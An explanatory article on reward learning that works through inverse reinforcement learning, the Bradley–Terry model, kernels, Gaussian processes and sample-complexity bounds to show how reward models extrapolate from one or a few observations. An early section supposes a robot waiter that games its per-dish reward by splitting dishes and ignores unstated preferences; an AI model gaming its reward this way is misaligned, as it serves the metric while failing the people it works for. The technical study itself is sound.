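# How reward models generalise from one or a few observations

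## Learning a reward from human behaviour and choices

A reward function assigns a number to every state of the world, or to every response of a language model, with higher numbers for what people want more. A reward model is a reward function with adjustable parameters, which developers fit to evidence of what people want, such as something a person did, a choice between two options, or the condition in which somebody left a room. An artificial agent then learns to act in ways that get high numbers. The evidence is always limited, but the situations an agent can get into mostly aren't, so a reward model often has to score cases that the evidence doesn't cover. When there are only one or a few pieces of evidence, nearly all of its scores depend on how it extrapolates.

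### States, actions, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) uses the example of a household robot. Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door, and there is a vase in the middle of the room.

A state describes the situation at one moment, for example where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. An action is something the robot can do in that state, such as a step to the left. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, or gives each action a probability. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and the reward function.

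The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with a discount factor that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Suppose the reward is 1 on arrival at the purple door and 0 everywhere else. The straight route takes four steps and runs through the vase, while the detour takes six. With a discount factor of 0.9, the straight route has a return of 0.9⁴, about 0.66, and the detour has a return of 0.9⁶, about 0.53. The best policy therefore breaks the vase, because the reward function has no term for vases.

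### Why not write the reward by hand?

Adding a penalty for broken vases would be enough for this room, but a real home would need many such additions. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019), a plain-language account of the same research, gives the example of a robot waiter that earns 1 for each dish it serves. The robot might track dirt over the furniture because cleaning takes time, knock over the wine cabinet in its hurry, carry on serving through a power cut, or split each dish into several smaller ones to serve more. People forget to mention such preferences because the world around them already satisfies them.

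Sometimes it is unclear how to write even the main term of a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and no obvious formula turns sensor readings into a measure of how clean the table is. Where a formula does exist, it may need a lot of tuning. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses the example of a car merging onto a freeway. A reward for matching the speed of the traffic covers only part of a good merge, because it leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind.

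The problem persists when a language model writes the reward function. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had a language model write reward functions for three tasks (setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, dosing insulin and driving on a highway). They scored each function by how closely its ranking of 500 trajectories agreed with the ranking under the true reward. Giving the model an extremely detailed description of the true reward often produced no better agreement than giving it no description.

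The main reason to learn a reward instead of having the robot copy Alice's actions is that her preferences usually still apply when the environment changes. Arora and Doshi cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a policy fits one environment, and even a slight change in that environment can make it useless. If the vase is moved a metre to the left, Alice's old path may run into it, but she still wants to keep the vase whole. This advantage depends on the learned reward being right about situations that Alice never demonstrated.

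### Three kinds of evidence

The oldest kind of evidence, or observation, in this literature is the demonstration, a trajectory that a person produced while pursuing their own ends. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from such behaviour by assuming that the person was pursuing that reward. Demonstrations can be plentiful when people produce them anyway. For *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) recorded about 13,000 trips by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over twelve weeks. After discarding unusable trips, they fitted their model to roughly 1,850 and kept 7,403 for testing.

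A pairwise comparison is easier for the person, who only has to look at two options and pick one. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and most answers took three to five seconds. Training with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched training on the true reward for several simulated robot tasks, while 5,500 comparisons per game gave more mixed results on Atari. For a language model, the two options are responses to the same prompt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical dataset as a long list of triples, each containing a prompt, the response somebody preferred, and the one they rejected.

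The third kind of evidence is a single state that a person left behind. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) mentions a row of shoes that somebody put effort into lining up at the entrance of a house. An intact vase in a busy room is similar evidence. The state is the only observation, and it doesn't include the actions that led to it.

The number of observations is only a rough guide to how much they reveal. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a small grid world in which a robot can cross a rug or go round it to reach a goal. Comparing two paths that both reach the goal gives information about the rug but none about the goal. A demonstration rules out more, because the person implicitly rejected every other path, including those that end elsewhere. This extra information depends on an assumption about which other paths the person could have taken, and the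 inference is less reliable if that assumption is wrong.

### From behaviour to a likelihood

Fitting a reward model requires a formula for how probable the observed behaviour would be if a given reward function were the true one. This probability is called the likelihood, and fitting usually means searching for the parameters that maximise it. Most methods use one of two formulas.

For demonstrations, the usual assumption is a Boltzmann-rational person, someone who tends towards better trajectories without always choosing the best:

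$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta R_\theta(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta R_\theta(\tau')}}$$

Here τ (tau) is the trajectory the person demonstrated, θ (theta) is the set of reward model parameters, and R_θ(τ) is the trajectory's total reward under those parameters. The constant e is about 2.718, and the sum in the denominator runs over every trajectory τ′ the person could have taken, so that the probabilities add up to one. The coefficient β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best trajectory gets nearly all the probability. For example, if three routes to the door have total rewards of 2, 1 and 1, and β is 1, the best route has a probability of about 58 percent and the others about 21 percent each.

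IRL with this likelihood is called maximum-entropy IRL, after the way Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula (with β = 1). They described each road segment by a few features and looked for a probability distribution over routes whose average features matched those of the demonstrated trips. Many distributions do, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond the match. When each road always leads to the same place, this distribution has the exponential form above.

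The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and uses it to compute each route's probability. It then compares the average features of those routes with the features of the real trips, adjusts the weights to narrow the difference, and repeats the process with the new weights. If the drivers cover more interstate miles than the current weights predict, the algorithm raises the weight on interstate miles.

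This formula can go wrong when an action's outcome is partly random. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the example of a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to disaster otherwise. A simple extension of the formula treats the lucky outcome almost as if the person could choose it, and so predicts too much risk-taking. Maximum causal entropy IRL fixes this by basing each action's probability on the future reward expected to follow it. Shah and colleagues build on this version.

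For comparisons, the standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers option A to option B, and r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options. The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If a clip in which the robot walks round the vase has a reward of 2, and one in which it breaks the vase has a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1.5. The probability is then 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.82, so the model predicts that about 82 people in 100 would choose the first clip. A difference of 0 gives even odds, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 percent.

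Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the prediction at 82 percent, because the prediction depends only on the difference between them. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences, and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value.

The Bradley–Terry model and the maximum-entropy likelihood are special cases of the same formula. Jeon and colleagues treat every observation as a choice from a set of options, where the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward. If the set contains two clips, the result is Bradley–Terry. If it contains every trajectory the person could have taken, the result is the maximum-entropy likelihood. With some extra work, the set can also consist of the states a person might have left behind.

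People do not choose quite as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Christiano and colleagues found that raters make some mistakes however obvious the answer is, so they assumed that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95 percent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists errors that are harder to model as noise: a rater may favour a response because it is longer, or because it sounds confident when it is wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the Bradley–Terry assumption potentially limiting and drop it when a language model supplies the preferences. The assumption is still the usual choice for training language models, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it a useful approximation that often works well.

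### Tables, features and networks

Neither likelihood specifies what kind of function the reward is. The most literal choice is a table with an independent parameter for every state. If Alice's room has 25 squares and the vase is either whole or broken, there are 50 states, so there are 50 parameters to learn. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) uses tables for problems with a finite number of states and a linear form for problems where that number may be infinite.

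A linear reward starts from a feature function, which maps a state to a short list of numbers that describe it. For the room these might be whether the robot is at the purple door, whether it stands on the carpet, and how many vases are broken. The reward is a weighted sum:

$$r(s) = w_1 f_1(s) + w_2 f_2(s) + w_3 f_3(s)$$

The designer supplies the features f₁ to f₃, and only the weights w₁ to w₃ are learned from the observations. This can leave far fewer numbers to learn. The Pittsburgh road network had over 300,000 segments, so a table would have needed more than 300,000 numbers, most of them for streets that few of the taxis used. Ziebart and colleagues described the roads with 22 features (road type, speed, number of lanes, kinds of turn) and learned a weight for each. Linear rewards are still in use, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose one in 2026, partly because it makes informative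 questions easier to select.

A neural network computes the reward from the raw description of a state, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a response, through many layers of adjustable parameters. In effect, it learns the features along with the weights. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) used neural networks in maximum-entropy IRL to capture complex, non-linear rewards. Gleave and Toyer point out that the likelihood still makes sense with a non-linear reward, but the argument from matching features no longer applies, although the method seems to work well in practice. For language models, the reward model is usually a transformer, the type of network behind the language models themselves, with an added output that produces a single number at the end of the response.

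### Expressiveness and generalisation

Expressiveness, or capacity, is the range of reward functions a model can represent. A table can represent any reward function on its list of states. The three-feature reward for Alice's room is less expressive because it must give the same number to any two states with the same features. If she minds the robot standing in front of the television, no setting of the weights can express that. A large neural network is much closer in expressiveness to the table than to the three-feature reward.

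Arora and Doshi define generalisation as extrapolating what a model has learned to states and actions absent from the demonstrations, and to tasks that start from a different point. One way to measure it is to test the model on demonstrations held back from training. Ziebart and colleagues fitted a model with 22 weights to some 1,850 trips and tested it on 7,403 others. On average, the route the model rated most likely shared 79 percent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72 percent for a rule that predicts the fastest route.

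Suppose the robot has watched Alice walk round the vase once. It then enters her kitchen, where there is no vase, but there is a glass jug on the floor and a rug by the stove. The model must assign a reward to a state in which the jug is broken. Alice may have wanted to protect everything fragile, or only that one vase. Her walk also fits a degenerate reward, which matches the evidence but carries no useful preference, such as 1 for each state she passed through and 0 for all others. Gleave and Toyer observe that rewards which fit the same demonstrations can lead to different best policies, perhaps only in states that no demonstration reached. If two reward functions assign the same rewards to everything Alice could have done in the living room but different rewards in the kitchen, her walk is equally likely under both. The reward for the broken jug therefore has to come from the form of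 the reward function or from assumptions that somebody built in before the demonstration.

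## How one observation changes a reward model

Suppose developers let a reward model be any function of the state and fit it to the one state in which Alice left her living room. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the research on the robot and the vase, argued in 2019 that they would typically get a reward of 1 for the observed state and 0 for every other state. He added that IRL from full demonstrations has the same problem. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) repeated the argument in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* to explain why they had not trained a single neural network to compute the whole reward. They wrote that one state contains too little information to identify the features the network would need, so the network might just learn to recognise that state.

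A robot with this reward would try to put the living room back exactly as Alice left it, including the dust. In her kitchen, no state matches the observed one, so every state would get a reward of 0, whether the glass jug was whole or broken.

The argument is plausible, but Lindner and colleagues did not test it. Their appendices list several variations that failed, such as simulating further into the past and updating the features during training with recorded simulator data, but none of these trained a single network on one state to produce the whole reward. Whether such a network would learn the degenerate reward depends on which rewards fit the evidence and how training selects among them.

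### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

The problem is much older than learning from single states. In 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* called it degeneracy, meaning that any observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. This set always includes the all-zero reward, under which every policy is optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out.

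The word "degenerate" has more than one use in this literature. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) uses it for constant rewards, which give every state the same number. In Shah's example, the degenerate reward gives one state a different number from all the rest. Both kinds of reward fit the evidence in some sense but are useless as a guide to what Alice wants, and they need different remedies.

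The maximum-entropy likelihood deals with the constant reward. If all rewards are equal, this likelihood predicts that Alice chooses at random, which is a poor explanation of somebody who walks round the vase every time. It leaves a good deal of ambiguity, though. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out a formula for every reward function that leads to a given maximum-entropy policy:

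$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\nu_{t+1}(s')]$$

Here π_t(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s at time t, γ (gamma) is the discount factor, and s′ is the next state. The function ν (nu) can assign any number to any state at any time, as long as it is 0 at the end. Each choice of ν gives a different reward function that produces the same behaviour.

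For example, if the discount factor is 0.9 and ν is 10 for the rug, Alice loses 9 units of reward when she steps onto the rug and gains 10 one step later. When she steps on, that later 10 is worth 9, so the two amounts cancel and she has no new reason to use the rug or avoid it. Watching her for longer in the same room would not reveal whether her real reward includes these two amounts.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, but that demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can determine it if the person follows a maximum-entropy policy. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe the reward as only partially identifiable from a policy. They add that inferring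 it requires a model of how behaviour depends on reward, and in humans this relationship is very complex.

All of these results assume an observer who has seen an entire policy, and one observation gives far less information. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that much of the work in IRL adds structure to the problem until it has a definite answer.

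### A worked example with six end states

Suppose Alice has a vase that can end the day intact or broken, and on the left, in the middle or on the right of the room, which makes six possible end states. She can bring about each one equally easily, and she is Boltzmann-rational, so she picks each with probability proportional to e raised to its reward. The robot observes that the vase ends the day intact and on the right.

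When all six parameters of a tabular reward start at 0, the model gives each state a probability of 1/6. A gradient step changes each parameter in proportion to the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to that parameter. For the observed state, this slope is 1 minus its predicted probability, or 5/6. For each other state, it is the negative of the predicted probability, or −1/6. With a step size of 1, these slopes are also the new rewards.

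Adding the same number to every reward changes no prediction, so we can add 1/6 to all six. The observed state then has a reward of exactly 1 and the others exactly 0, so one step has produced the degenerate reward. "Intact, left" and "broken, left" tie because the observation affected them in the same way.

More steps on the same observation widen the reward gap between the observed state and the rest, but they don't break the tie among the unobserved states. With a gap of 1, the model gives the observed state a probability of 35 percent, and with a gap of 5 it gives about 97 percent. A larger gap always fits the observation better, so the gap can grow without limit. Developers can prevent this with a prior, an assumption made in advance that large rewards are improbable. A Gaussian prior with a variance of 1 on each parameter stops the gap at about 0.82, but the five unobserved states still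 tie.

Some remedies for the constant reward produce this same result. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* suggests picking the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from other policies. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) similarly proposes maximising the difference in expected reward between the expert and a worse policy, such as one that acts at random. This rules out a constant reward, and the paper reports that it works with only a few trajectories from the worse policy. In the table, with rewards limited to between 0 and 1, the difference between Alice's choice and a random choice is 5/6 of the observed state's reward minus 1/6 of each of the others. It is largest when the observed state's reward is 1 and the others are 0.

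A preference for sparse rewards, which have few non-zero entries, has the same weakness when the only evidence is one observed state. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* uses sparsity as one way to choose among the rewards that fit a whole policy. With one state and a reward stored as a table, the degenerate reward has a single non-zero entry, and any reward that favours the observed state needs at least one.

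### The same observation with features

The model now has four features, one for "intact" and one for each of the three locations. Each feature is 1 when it applies and 0 when it doesn't. The reward is linear in these features, and all the weights start at 0.

The slope for each weight is the feature's value in the observed state minus its average value under the model's current predictions. The vase is intact in half of the six states, so the weight on "intact" becomes 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The weight on "right" becomes 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and the weights on "left" and "middle" each become 0 − 1/3 = −1/3.

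After one observation of a vase on the right, the model rates an intact vase on the left above a broken one, although it has observed neither. "Intact, left" gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, while "broken, left" gets −1/3.

But the observation has also made the reward depend on location, which may not matter to Alice. "Broken, right" gets 2/3 and "intact, left" gets only 1/6, so a robot choosing between these two states would pick the broken vase. Repeating the same observation makes the error worse by widening this gap. A different observation helps. If the robot also sees "intact, left" and takes one step on the average of the two observations, "intact, left" rises to 2/3 and "broken, right" falls to 1/6, but "intact, middle" still only ties with "broken, right".

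Shah and colleagues saw a mild version of this in their 2019 experiments, which used hand-written features. From a room with apples in a basket, their algorithm inferred a reward for apples in baskets and a penalty for apples left on trees, but also a small reward for carrying an apple. That extra reward did no harm in that test. Shah and colleagues also note that an inferred reward is very likely to give the observed state the highest value, as happens with "intact, right" here.

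The designer's choice of features can affect what the model learns from one observation, even when it doesn't change which reward functions the model can represent. Suppose she adds a fifth feature for "broken". The model can represent the same reward functions as before, because it could already assign any difference in reward between broken and intact vases. But after one step the new feature's weight is −1/2, so the reward for "broken, right" is 1/6 instead of 2/3, the same as for "intact, left".

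### How similarity spreads the update

A single formula covers the table and both sets of features. Write k(s, s′) for the dot product of the features of two states, which means multiplying the features pairwise and adding up the results. With features that are all 0 or 1, it counts how many features apply to both states. A gradient step of size η (eta) on one observed state s* then changes the reward of any state s by

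$$\Delta r(s) = \eta\left[k(s, s^*) - \sum_{s'} p(s')\,k(s, s')\right]$$

where p(s′) is the probability that the current model gives to state s′. The first term measures how similar s is to the observed state. The second measures how similar s is, on average, to the states the model expected. A state gains reward when it resembles what happened more than what the model predicted.

The formula follows from the update to the weights. Each weight changes by η times the amount by which the observed value of its feature exceeds the expected value. The reward of s changes by the sum of these weight changes, each multiplied by the corresponding feature of s.

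With the four original features, k between "intact, left" and the observed state is 1, because they share only the feature "intact". The average k between "intact, left" and all six states is 5/6, so the difference is 1/6, as before.

A tabular reward is the special case in which each state has a feature that no other state shares, so k is 1 between a state and itself and 0 between any two different states. The first term is then zero for every unobserved state, and the second term lowers each of their rewards by that state's predicted probability. If all rewards start at zero, these probabilities are equal, so the unobserved states end up with equal rewards.

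The second term can be essential. As a simple comparison method, Lindner and colleagues rewarded states only for having features similar to those of the observed state, which amounts to dropping the second term. This method failed in the room with the vase. One feature counted broken vases, and because the observed state had none, the method gave that feature no weight. Subtracting the expected count would have made the weight negative. The researchers note that counting unbroken vases instead would probably have fixed the problem.

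The function k is called a kernel, and it need not come from a list of features that a designer wrote down. The last column of the table below uses a kernel in which the condition of the vase matters more than its location. The similarity is 1 between a state and itself, 0.8 between states that differ only in location, 0.2 between states that differ only in condition, and 0.16 between states that differ in both. All the figures in the table are rewards after one step of size 1 from zero.

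| End state | Tabular reward | Four features | Kernel that favours condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, right (observed) | 0.83 | 1.17 | 0.48 |
| Intact, middle | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Intact, left | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Broken, right | −0.17 | 0.67 | −0.32 |
| Broken, middle | −0.17 | −0.33 | −0.36 |
| Broken, left | −0.17 | −0.33 | −0.36 |

Only the last model ranks every intact vase above every broken one. All three models had the same evidence, so the difference comes from the similarities, which somebody chose before the observation.

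### Neural networks

A neural network doesn't have a fixed list of features, but the same formula approximately describes a small gradient step. The slopes of the network's output for state s with respect to each of its parameters replace the features, and k(s, s′) is the dot product of the lists of slopes for the two states. It is large when parameter changes that would raise the reward of one state would also raise the reward of the other. This k is called the neural tangent kernel. Unlike the kernel of a linear reward, it changes during training.

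A large network can represent the degenerate reward, or something very close to it, but training won't necessarily find it. A training step that raises the reward of "intact, right" usually shifts the rewards of the other five states too, by different amounts. Those rewards would stay tied only if the network treated the five states alike, as the table does.

The likelihood does not favour the degenerate reward in the long run either. Compare two rewards that both give 100 to the observed state. The first gives 0 to all the others, while the second gives 50 to the two other intact states and 0 to the broken ones. Both give the observation a probability of practically 1, so the likelihood hardly distinguishes between them. The outcome therefore depends on the network's design, its initial parameters and how long training lasts.

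This supports one half of the argument from Lindner and colleagues. A single state can't show whether Alice cared about the vase, its location or something else, so a network has to get that information from elsewhere. It is less clear that the network would merely identify the observed state, because it might instead generalise widely and wrongly. In a photograph of the room, moving the vase across the room changes many more pixels than a crack in it does. A network that starts out sensitive mostly to large pixel differences would treat "broken, right" as the closest match to the observation.

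If training adjusts only the network's last layer, k is the dot product of the features that the earlier layers compute. Lindner and colleagues did this by first learning the features from simulator data, then fitting only a linear reward to the observed state.

### Choosing the similarity directly

In 2011, Sergey Levine, Zoran Popović and Vladlen Koltun noted in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* that one can choose the rewards directly, without restricting their form, to make the demonstrations as likely as possible. However, they noted that the result is unlikely to have a meaningful structure or carry over to new states. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of the features avoids this, but fails if the true reward does not have that form.

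Their solution was a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Before any evidence arrives, the rewards of any group of states follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and the kernel specifies how strongly the reward of one state is correlated with that of another. The designer therefore chooses k directly. The basic kernel of Levine and colleagues is, apart from a small correction for noise,

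$$k(x, x') = v \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m \lambda_m (x_m - x'_m)^2\right)$$

where x and x′ are the feature lists of two states, v sets the overall scale, and λ_m (lambda) is the relevance of feature m. If a feature has a high relevance, states that differ in it can have very different rewards. If its relevance is near zero, differences in it hardly matter.

In the six-state example, a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel gives nearly the same formula as before. The most probable reward of each state is its similarity to the observed state minus its average similarity to all six states, but the average now uses the fitted model's predictions. The prior also keeps the rewards finite.

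The relevances control how far one observation spreads. If they are all very large, any two different states have a similarity of almost 0, and the model behaves like the table again. If they are all 0, every pair of states is equally similar, the two terms of the formula cancel, and the model learns nothing. Levine and colleagues needed an additional prior to guard against this second extreme, because without it their fitting procedure could increase its objective without limit by shrinking the relevances towards 0.

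The method learns both the relevances and the rewards from the demonstrations. It then predicts a new state's reward from its similarity to states whose rewards it has estimated. Suppose v is 1 and the method has estimated the reward of only one state, also as 1. A new state with a similarity of 0.8 to that state would get a predicted reward of 0.8.

Levine and colleagues tested this on a grid of 32 by 32 squares scattered with coloured objects. A square's reward was positive if it was within three squares of one colour and within two squares of a second, negative if it met only the first condition, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of the distances to the objects can express this rule. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the Gaussian process consistently found rewards that led to behaviour as good as the true reward did. The linear version of maximum-entropy IRL did worse,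 even with more demonstrations.

A second test used a simulated highway on which the driver wanted to go fast, except near police vehicles. On the highways that provided the demonstrations, the Gaussian process did only modestly better than earlier methods when the features were discrete. It did much better on new highways, so the earlier methods had apparently found rewards that worked on the original highways without capturing what the driver wanted.

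These results don't show that the method can learn from one observation. The smallest experiments used four demonstrations on the grid and two on the highway, and each demonstration contained several choices. A single end state gives almost no information about which features are relevant, so the relevances would have to come from the prior. The researchers also picked tasks that are hard for linear rewards, and expected linear methods to do about as well given good features. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) later found that the linear version of its method needed fewer examples with good features, while the Gaussian-process version could work with much poorer features.

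Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, represented the observed decisions as preference graphs. They reported that on small problems their method was more accurate than an established algorithm and less sensitive to the number of observations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) stacked several Gaussian processes so that the model could learn its features along with the reward. This makes the model less dependent on good initial features, but again means that more must be learned from the demonstrations.

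### One comparison between two answers

A comparison changes a reward model in a similar way. Suppose a person prefers answer A to answer B, and let p be the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gave to this choice beforehand. One gradient step changes the reward of any answer s by

$$\Delta r(s) = \eta\,(1 - p)\,\left[k(s, A) - k(s, B)\right]$$

When a reward model is trained on one comparison in which answer A was chosen over answer B, another answer gains reward if it is more similar to A than to B. The update is larger when the model had assigned a lower probability to that choice.

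If every answer has an independent score, k is 0 between different answers. When all scores start at 0, a step of size 1 moves A to 1/2 and B to −1/2 and leaves every other answer at 0. Suppose the question was about the dose of a medicine, and A was right and B was wrong. A third answer that repeats B's mistake in other words still scores 0, so it ranks above B.

Training again on the same comparison widens the gap between A and B from 1 to about 1.54, and after a thousand steps it is about 7.6. The gap keeps growing because a larger gap always makes the observed choice more probable. The third answer stays at 0.

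With the original four shared features, the comparison can be more informative than the single end state was. Suppose Alice prefers "intact, right" to "broken, right". The location is the same on both sides, so its weights stay at 0. One step gives "intact" a weight of 1/2, and every intact vase now ranks above every broken one. If she had compared "intact, right" with "broken, left" instead, the model would also have put a weight of 1/2 on "right" and −1/2 on "left", and the vase's condition would again be confused with its location.

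In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) showed how much a single comparison can distort a reward model, even in a large dataset. They wanted to explain why reward models for language models often get worse on new comparisons after just one pass through the training data. Their example has three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first option has a 73 percent chance of winning that one comparison. If the third option wins instead, its best-fitting score is infinitely higher than the first option's. A policy that maximises the learned reward would then choose the third option, even though its true reward is 0.

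Zhu and colleagues also proved more generally that, for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-option problem in which the fitted model's error on new comparisons has at least a 9 percent chance of being arbitrarily large. With more options, this chance can come close to 1. The failure depends on coverage. If the mix of comparisons stays fixed as their number grows, the fitted scores converge to the true ones.

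Stopping training early limits the damage. Zhu and colleagues calculated that after one gradient step from equal scores, each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, the first option would have about 731 wins and 269 losses against the second. Even if it loses its one comparison with the third, its wins minus losses come to about 461, against 1 for the third, so the right option still ranks first. But the second option gets about −462, far below the third, although the two are equally good, because the scores partly reflect how often people compared each option.

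Iterative data smoothing changes the training labels as well as the model. A label starts at 1 for the preferred answer, and after each pass through the data, the algorithm moves it part of the way towards the probability the model currently predicts. When people have compared a pair many times, the model's scores adjust well before the labels have moved much. When they have compared it only once, the label drifts towards 1/2 before the scores have moved far, so the gap between the two answers' scores stays small.

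They tested the method on reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using comparisons labelled by a larger reward model. Standard training began to overfit after one or two passes, while the error with smoothing fell and then levelled off. The method still needs suitable step sizes and a stopping point. In their mathematical model, training comes to rest only when the two answers have equal scores and the label is 1/2, so training for long enough would erase even a well-supported preference. Smoothing also does nothing for an answer that nobody compared, which keeps its starting score if each answer is scored separately.

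## What expressiveness costs and what it buys

The features that let one observation of a vase affect the rewards of other states also limit which preferences the model can describe. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, a textbook, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) split the error of a fitted model into two parts:

$$\text{total error} = \text{approximation error} + \text{estimation error}$$

The approximation error is the error of the best function in the class, which is the set of functions the model can represent. Collecting more data does not change it. The estimation error is the fitted function's additional error, which arises because the data were too limited to identify the best function. Enlarging the class can reduce the approximation error but may also increase the estimation error.

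### A preference that additive features miss

In the six-state example, the four-feature reward was a weight for "intact" plus a weight for the location. Suppose Alice likes the vase on the left of the room, but on the right it blocks the television, and she would rather somebody broke it and threw the pieces away. The additive reward can't describe both preferences, because the difference in reward between an intact and a broken vase in the same place is always the weight on "intact", which would have to be positive on the left and negative on the right. Even the best weights get one of the two preferences wrong, and more data would not help.

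Adding products of features fixes this. The product of "intact" and "left" is 1 only when the vase is intact and on the left, and it gets its own weight. With a product for each location, the model can give the six states any six numbers, as a tabular reward can.

But evidence about one side of the room now implies nothing about the other. Suppose another person prefers "intact, right" to "broken, right". The additive model has to predict the same preference on the left, because one weight covers both sides. With the products, the comparison only suggests that the weights on "intact" and "intact and right" have a positive sum, and it leaves the weight on "intact and left" unconstrained.

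Training may still generalise somewhat from one observation to other cases. If the model keeps the original features alongside the products and all weights start at 0, one gradient step on "intact, right" puts the score of "intact, left" 1/3 above that of "broken, left". The gap was 1/2 without the products, and it is 0 in the tabular form, which leaves out the original features.

Language models have the same problem when no setting of the reward model's parameters matches what people want. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that if the language model can represent the best policy for the learned reward, that policy's true value falls short of the best possible by at most the reward model's largest error in estimating how much better one answer is than another. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025)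 proposes keeping a simple reward model and fitting a second, more complex model of people's preferences to make the first more accurate.

### How many examples a class needs

Estimation error is easiest to calculate for a reward that gives 1 to acceptable states and 0 to all others. Suppose each state has ten yes/no attributes, such as whether the vase is intact and whether the door is closed, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Alice correctly labels randomly drawn states as acceptable or not, and the developers pick any reward in their class that agrees with all her labels. If the class contains the true reward, the following number of examples, m, is enough:

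$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here |H| is the number of rewards in the class, ε (epsilon) is the share of new states the developers are willing to get wrong, and δ (delta) is the allowed probability that an unlucky draw makes the error larger than ε. Schapire and Cofer (2018) state this result in their lecture notes, *Theoretical Machine Learning*.

A reward with an error above ε agrees with one random label with probability below 1 − ε, and with m random labels with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any such reward in the class agrees with all m labels is therefore at most |H| times e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

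A larger class of rewards needs more data because it contains more that fit the data by luck. Schapire showed this to his students by flipping coins to label each whole number from 1 to 30 with a 0 or a 1, then asking them to write down their own labels without seeing his. The student who best matched his first ten labels got eight right, but only six of the next ten.

The table shows what the formula gives for ten attributes, with ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05.

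| Rewards in the class | Size of the class | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible labelling of the 1,024 states | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 7,128 |
| Conjunctions (lists of requirements) | 3¹⁰ = 59,049 | 140 |
| A single required attribute | 20 | 60 |
| Two candidate rewards | 2 | 37 |

A conjunction is a list of requirements that must all hold, such as "vase intact and door closed". It can require a yes, require a no or ignore each attribute, so ten attributes give 3¹⁰ conjunctions. Mohri, in *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets*, works through the same case with δ at 0.02 and gets 149 examples. Considering only conjunctions greatly reduces the number of examples needed, but no conjunction can describe Alice's wish for an intact vase on the left or a broken one on the right.

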